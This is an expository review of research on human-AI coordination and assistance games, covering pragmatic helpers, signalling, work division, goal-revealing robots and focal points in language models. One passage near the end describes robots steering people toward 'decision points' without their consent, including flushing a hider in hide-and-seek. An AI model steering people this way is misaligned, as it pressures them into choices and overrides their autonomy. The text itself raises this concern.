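Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replace the agreed plan with a model of how people teach. A *pedagogic* person takes into account what each action will tell the helper. A *pragmatic* helper knows this and interprets the actions accordingly. The person chooses action a with probability

P(a | s, h, b; θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, h, a, b; θ))

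Here s is the state, θ is the person's goal, and h is the probability the helper currently gives each possible goal. b is the helper's action, which the person sees before choosing. Q is the total reward the pair can expect from then on. The helper then updates h by Bayes' rule, using this formula for the probability of each action.

This looks like inverse planning with a softmax policy, but Q now depends on what the helper will do after seeing a, which depends on how the helper interprets a. The formula for the person's policy and the helper's update therefore depend on each other. The researchers solve them together, working backwards from the last step of the task. The person in this model has no separate wish to teach the helper and does so only as far as a better-informed helper is useful.

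One study tested the idea in a small simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Salad needs chopped spinach, and soup has none. Only the helper can purée tomatoes or toast bread. In one example, the simulated person wants soup, but the helper at first thinks salad is more likely. On the second turn, the person waits. A pragmatic helper reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal helper, which assumes the person acts as if the helper already knew the goal, doesn't make this inference.

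The table gives the success rate with four possible recipes, all equally likely at the start.

| How reliably the simulated person chooses | Literal helper, person ignores what it infers | Pragmatic helper, pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| never errs | 71% | 100% |

The pragmatic pair did about as well at β = 2.5 as the literal pair did when the simulated person never made a mistake. But both partners differ between the two pairs, and each helper has a correct model of the simulated person, so the results don't show what happens when only one partner adjusts.

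The same actions can also have more than one workable interpretation. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who can press a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The partners can match the colours, which seems natural, or use the opposite code, which works equally well if both expect it. If each expects a different code, the helper brings the wrong object every time.

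### One round of reasoning

Solving the full loop takes too long for most tasks. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac described a class of assistance games in which a single round of adjustment is enough. Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, has four stages:

1. It models a person who acts as if alone.
2. It models a literal helper who interprets that person's actions and sometimes errs in its response.
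3. It works out what a person who anticipated the literal helper would do.
4. It interprets the real person's action as coming from the person in stage 3.

In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person adds the third, then the robot adds the fourth. One shape, called "low" here, needs both remaining blocks at the side. The other, "tall", needs one at the side and one on top. The pair gains a point for each correct block and loses a point for each wrong one.

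Someone acting alone who wants the low shape always places a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either order works. If b is the helper's initial probability for the low shape, then after seeing a block placed at the side, a literal helper's posterior is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the helper puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the helper adds one at the side and again completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, the person can't get the low shape whatever they do.

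Stage 3 resolves the deadlock. The next table shows the person's expected score for each move when b is 0.2 and the imagined literal helper chooses by a softmax rule with β = 1.

| Person's block | Score if they want the low shape | Score if they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now does better by placing a block on top, because this leaves the literal helper less uncertain. A block at the side therefore means the low shape. If the person always makes the better move, the pragmatic helper's posterior for the low shape rises from 0.2 to 1 in one step. In practice, this helper always puts its block at the side, and the person's block decides the shape.

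Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the method finds the best possible pair of policies when each goal has its own signalling action and the person loses nothing by signalling. The program checks for these conditions and reports when they don't hold. When they do hold, its running time grows only in proportion to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each partner has. The researchers tested the method only by calculation on the block example, for a range of starting probabilities and levels of reliability.

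They acknowledge earlier doubts about whether pragmatic helpers rely too much on people teaching. The block example shows why this matters. Suppose people want the low shape one time in five, the helper knows this and nobody makes mistakes. The pairs would then build the right shape this often:

| Helper | Person acts as if alone | Person anticipates the helper |
|---|---|---|
| literal | 80% | 80% |
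| pragmatic | 60% | 100% |

The pragmatic helper gives the best result with people who take it into account and the worst with people who don't. Someone who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about the helper will place a block at the side half the time, and the helper will take this as a request for the low shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic helper gives people more control over the outcome even if its model of them is imperfect. That is true here, since anyone can get the tall shape by starting on top, but people first have to discover that this works.

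### Extra moves as signals

A helper can also learn a partner's signals from experience. *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a mute version of *Gnomes at Night*, a board game in which two players move one piece through a maze. Each player has different walls, so one can sometimes make a move that the other can't. Only one player, a simulated person in this study, knows where the treasure is.

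When a wall blocks the way, the simulated person adds extra moves that stand for the direction it needs, then hands over control. The helper finds the shortest route between the piece's earlier and present positions, removes it from the moves it has seen, and treats the rest as a signal. For each of its four possible moves, the helper learns a *finite automaton*, a simple set of rules that accepts some sequences and rejects others. During training, the helper guesses which move the simulated person wants, and the simulated person answers yes or no.

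For each of two maze sizes, the researchers ran 50 combinations of maze and treasure position 100 times each. Compared with a helper that moved more or less at random, the trained helper raised the success rate by 62 per cent in mazes of 9 by 9 cells and by 73 per cent in mazes of 12 by 12, although it had trained only on the smaller size. Its success rate was within 4 to 7 per cent of that of a helper given direct instructions, and the difference was not statistically significant. It needed more steps, because signalling takes extra moves.

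The simulated person also learned from the helper. When the helper didn't make the move the person wanted, the person assumed that a wall was in the way and planned around it. In the larger mazes, the person remembered an average of 40 such walls with the random helper, 44 per cent of them wrong, and 12 with the trained helper, 17 per cent of them wrong. A helper that misses a signal can therefore mislead the person about what the helper can do.

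These results are weak evidence of how a helper would do with someone new, because the simulated person used a code the researchers had fixed in advance and the helper learned it from direct feedback. By the end of training, the extra moves are close to an agreed set of signals, even though they look like ordinary movement.

### Dividing the work

Partners who share a goal may still need to work out who is doing what. In 2021, Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced Bayesian Delegation, which applies the logic of inverse planning to this problem in the cooking game *Overcooked*. As Shen and colleagues describe it, each program infers which subtasks the cooks are working on and coordinates accordingly.

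Suppose two cooks need to chop a tomato and fetch some plates. If one steps towards the tomato, the other can infer that the first will probably chop it, and can fetch the plates without either of them speaking. This is harder if both step towards the tomato at the same moment, because each has the same evidence about the other. If both then give way, both end up at the plates.

Shen and colleagues point out that the method relies on predefined recipes and rewards, which a designer must specify again for each new setting. In the Imagined We model, partners also divide work without talking, but they use signals to reveal what only one of them knows.

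### Getting the person to reveal a goal

A helper that doesn't know the recipe can do more than watch. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, published in September 2026, describes a robot that tries to bring about *critical decision points*, which are states where different goals call for different next actions. For each state, the program adds up how much the likely actions differ between every pair of goals:

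M(s) = Σ D(actions under goal i, actions under goal j)

Cell 4 of the corridor is a decision point because someone who wants the parcel usually moves right and someone who wants quiet usually moves left. With β = 1 and D equal to half the sum of the differences in probability, M is 0.58. If the chair and the parcel were both beyond the door, M would be 0, and an observer would learn nothing from the person's next step about which they wanted.

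In the main test, a robot and a person take turns preparing one of 30 meals. Salad and stew share many ingredients, so watching someone gather them reveals little about which dish they are making. The robot therefore finishes the gathering, and the person then has to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan, which shows the robot which dish it is. The robot finds such moves by planning four steps ahead and favouring actions that suit many recipes and are likely to lead to a choice that reveals the dish.

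With a simulated person, a meal took an average of 18.7 steps when every step was useful. The table shows how many more steps a meal took with each program.

| How the robot chose its actions | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| aimed for decision points, using the history of the task | 0.70 |
| aimed to learn as much as possible about the goal | 7.02 |
| aimed for decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
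| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The last figure isn't a fair measure of Bayesian Delegation as designed, because it assumed that both cooks act at once and the researchers had to adapt it to taking turns. The conditions also suited the new method. The simulated person never made a mistake or changed their mind, neither partner could wait, and the robot had a list of all 30 recipes and the ways to make them. In two demonstrations with a real robot, the new method took 1 and 3 extra steps while the others took 7 to 10, but one of the researchers played the person.

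The same approach works on someone who doesn't want to be understood. In a game of hide-and-seek, a robot briefly showed itself so that the hider would flee towards a decision point, then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went next. A real robot using this strategy caught a hider controlled by a researcher in an average of 27 time steps. Two simpler strategies took 24 and 39 steps longer.

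Acting to reveal a person's goal can also steer the person. The method doesn't depend on their consent, and the kitchen robot's score doesn't account for their comfort or preferred order of work. The robot does all the shared steps first, which leaves the person with only the choices that would reveal their goal. This may do no harm to someone who has already decided on salad, but someone who is still deciding while they chop may have to commit sooner than they would like, and the robot will treat the result as a goal they had all along. Asking would also interrupt them, but it would let them say that they don't know yet.

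An assistance game discourages the helper from steering the person in ways that hurt them on balance, because the helper receives the same reward as the person. This protects only what the reward includes, so the designer would have to include the value of choosing without being rushed. The helper would also have to allow for the person not having a goal yet.

### Partners with other habits

The block example showed how a wrong assumption about a partner can turn a good helper into a bad one. Programs that train together often have this problem with outsiders, as Woodward and colleagues' helper probably did with real participants. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues illustrate it with a small game in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026). One player sees a number from 1 to 4 and responds with an action, A, B, C or D. The other sees the action and either guesses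 the number, scoring 1 if right and −1 if wrong, or declines to guess and scores 0.

| Number | Action in the first pair's code | Action in the second pair's code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 2 | B | C |
| 3 | C | B |
| 4 | D | D |

Each pair scores 1 per round with its own code. If the pairs swap partners, they get the numbers 2 and 3 wrong every time, and their average falls to 0. Neither code is better, and more practice with the same partner would not reveal the problem.

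Much of the research on this failure uses a simplified version of *Overcooked* from a 2019 paper by Carroll and colleagues, whose title refers to "the utility of learning about humans". Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it, sometimes in a kitchen so small that they block each other. A common remedy is to train one program with a large and varied group of partners. Ni and colleagues argue that this tends to produce a generalist, which does passably with everyone but doesn't adapt to anyone. (Laidlaw and colleagues approached the problem from the other side, by training AssistanceZero with a simulated person based on recordings of real ones.)

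Ni and colleagues instead train several specialists. They start with ten pairs of programs that have slightly different rewards, and group the pairs by how well they do after swapping partners:

similarity of A and B = (total score after swapping) / (total score with their own partners)

If two pairs each score 200 together and 150 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.75. A separate specialist then learns to work with each group. When a new partner arrives, the program predicts the partner's next intended actions, such as picking up an onion, and uses these predictions to judge which group the partner most resembles. It then hands control to that group's specialist.

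With ten partners that the program had not trained with, this method did at least as well as a single generalist in six of seven kitchens. When the cooks had a limited view, it did at least as well in all seven. In the hardest kitchen, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 helped both methods, but it helped the specialists more. These new partners were also programs, trained much like the original ten. A person may not fit any of the groups, but the method will still choose the nearest one.

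### What stands out to both sides

When several arrangements work equally well and the partners have no shared history, people often choose the option that stands out. For example, when pairs of people can win a prize by naming the same number between 1 and 100, many say 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices *focal points*. They could solve the problem of the red and blue buttons if the same things stand out to the helper and the person.

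Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can coordinate in this way. They gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models couldn't communicate, and the order of the options varied. The researchers scored each group by multiplying the probability that two randomly chosen members gave the same answer by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1. If 70 per cent of a group choose one of four options and 10 per cent choose each of the others, the score is 4 × (0.49 + 0.03), or about 2.1.

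When told to coordinate, the main group of models, which included versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss, was competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People drew more on culture and personal meaning, while the models tended to choose whichever option was central in some way. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often, probably because they shared more assumptions.

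More reasoning didn't help the models. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long explanation and then chose the first option on the list, which works poorly when the partner's list is in a different order. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans made the models do as well as people or better. But the earlier participants came from two cities, and different options may stand out to other people.

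The researchers also paired models with recorded human choices in a bargaining game. Two players on a 9 by 9 board each decide, without talking, who should get each of several discs. If they agree, the chosen player receives the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. With the standard instructions, the human side averaged 32.0 points against GPT-oss-120B but only 18.8 against the smaller GPT-oss-20B. Both models averaged about 28.5 points themselves, so comparing only their own scores would have missed this difference. Asking the smaller model to choose what would stand out to a human raised the human side's average to 26.4.
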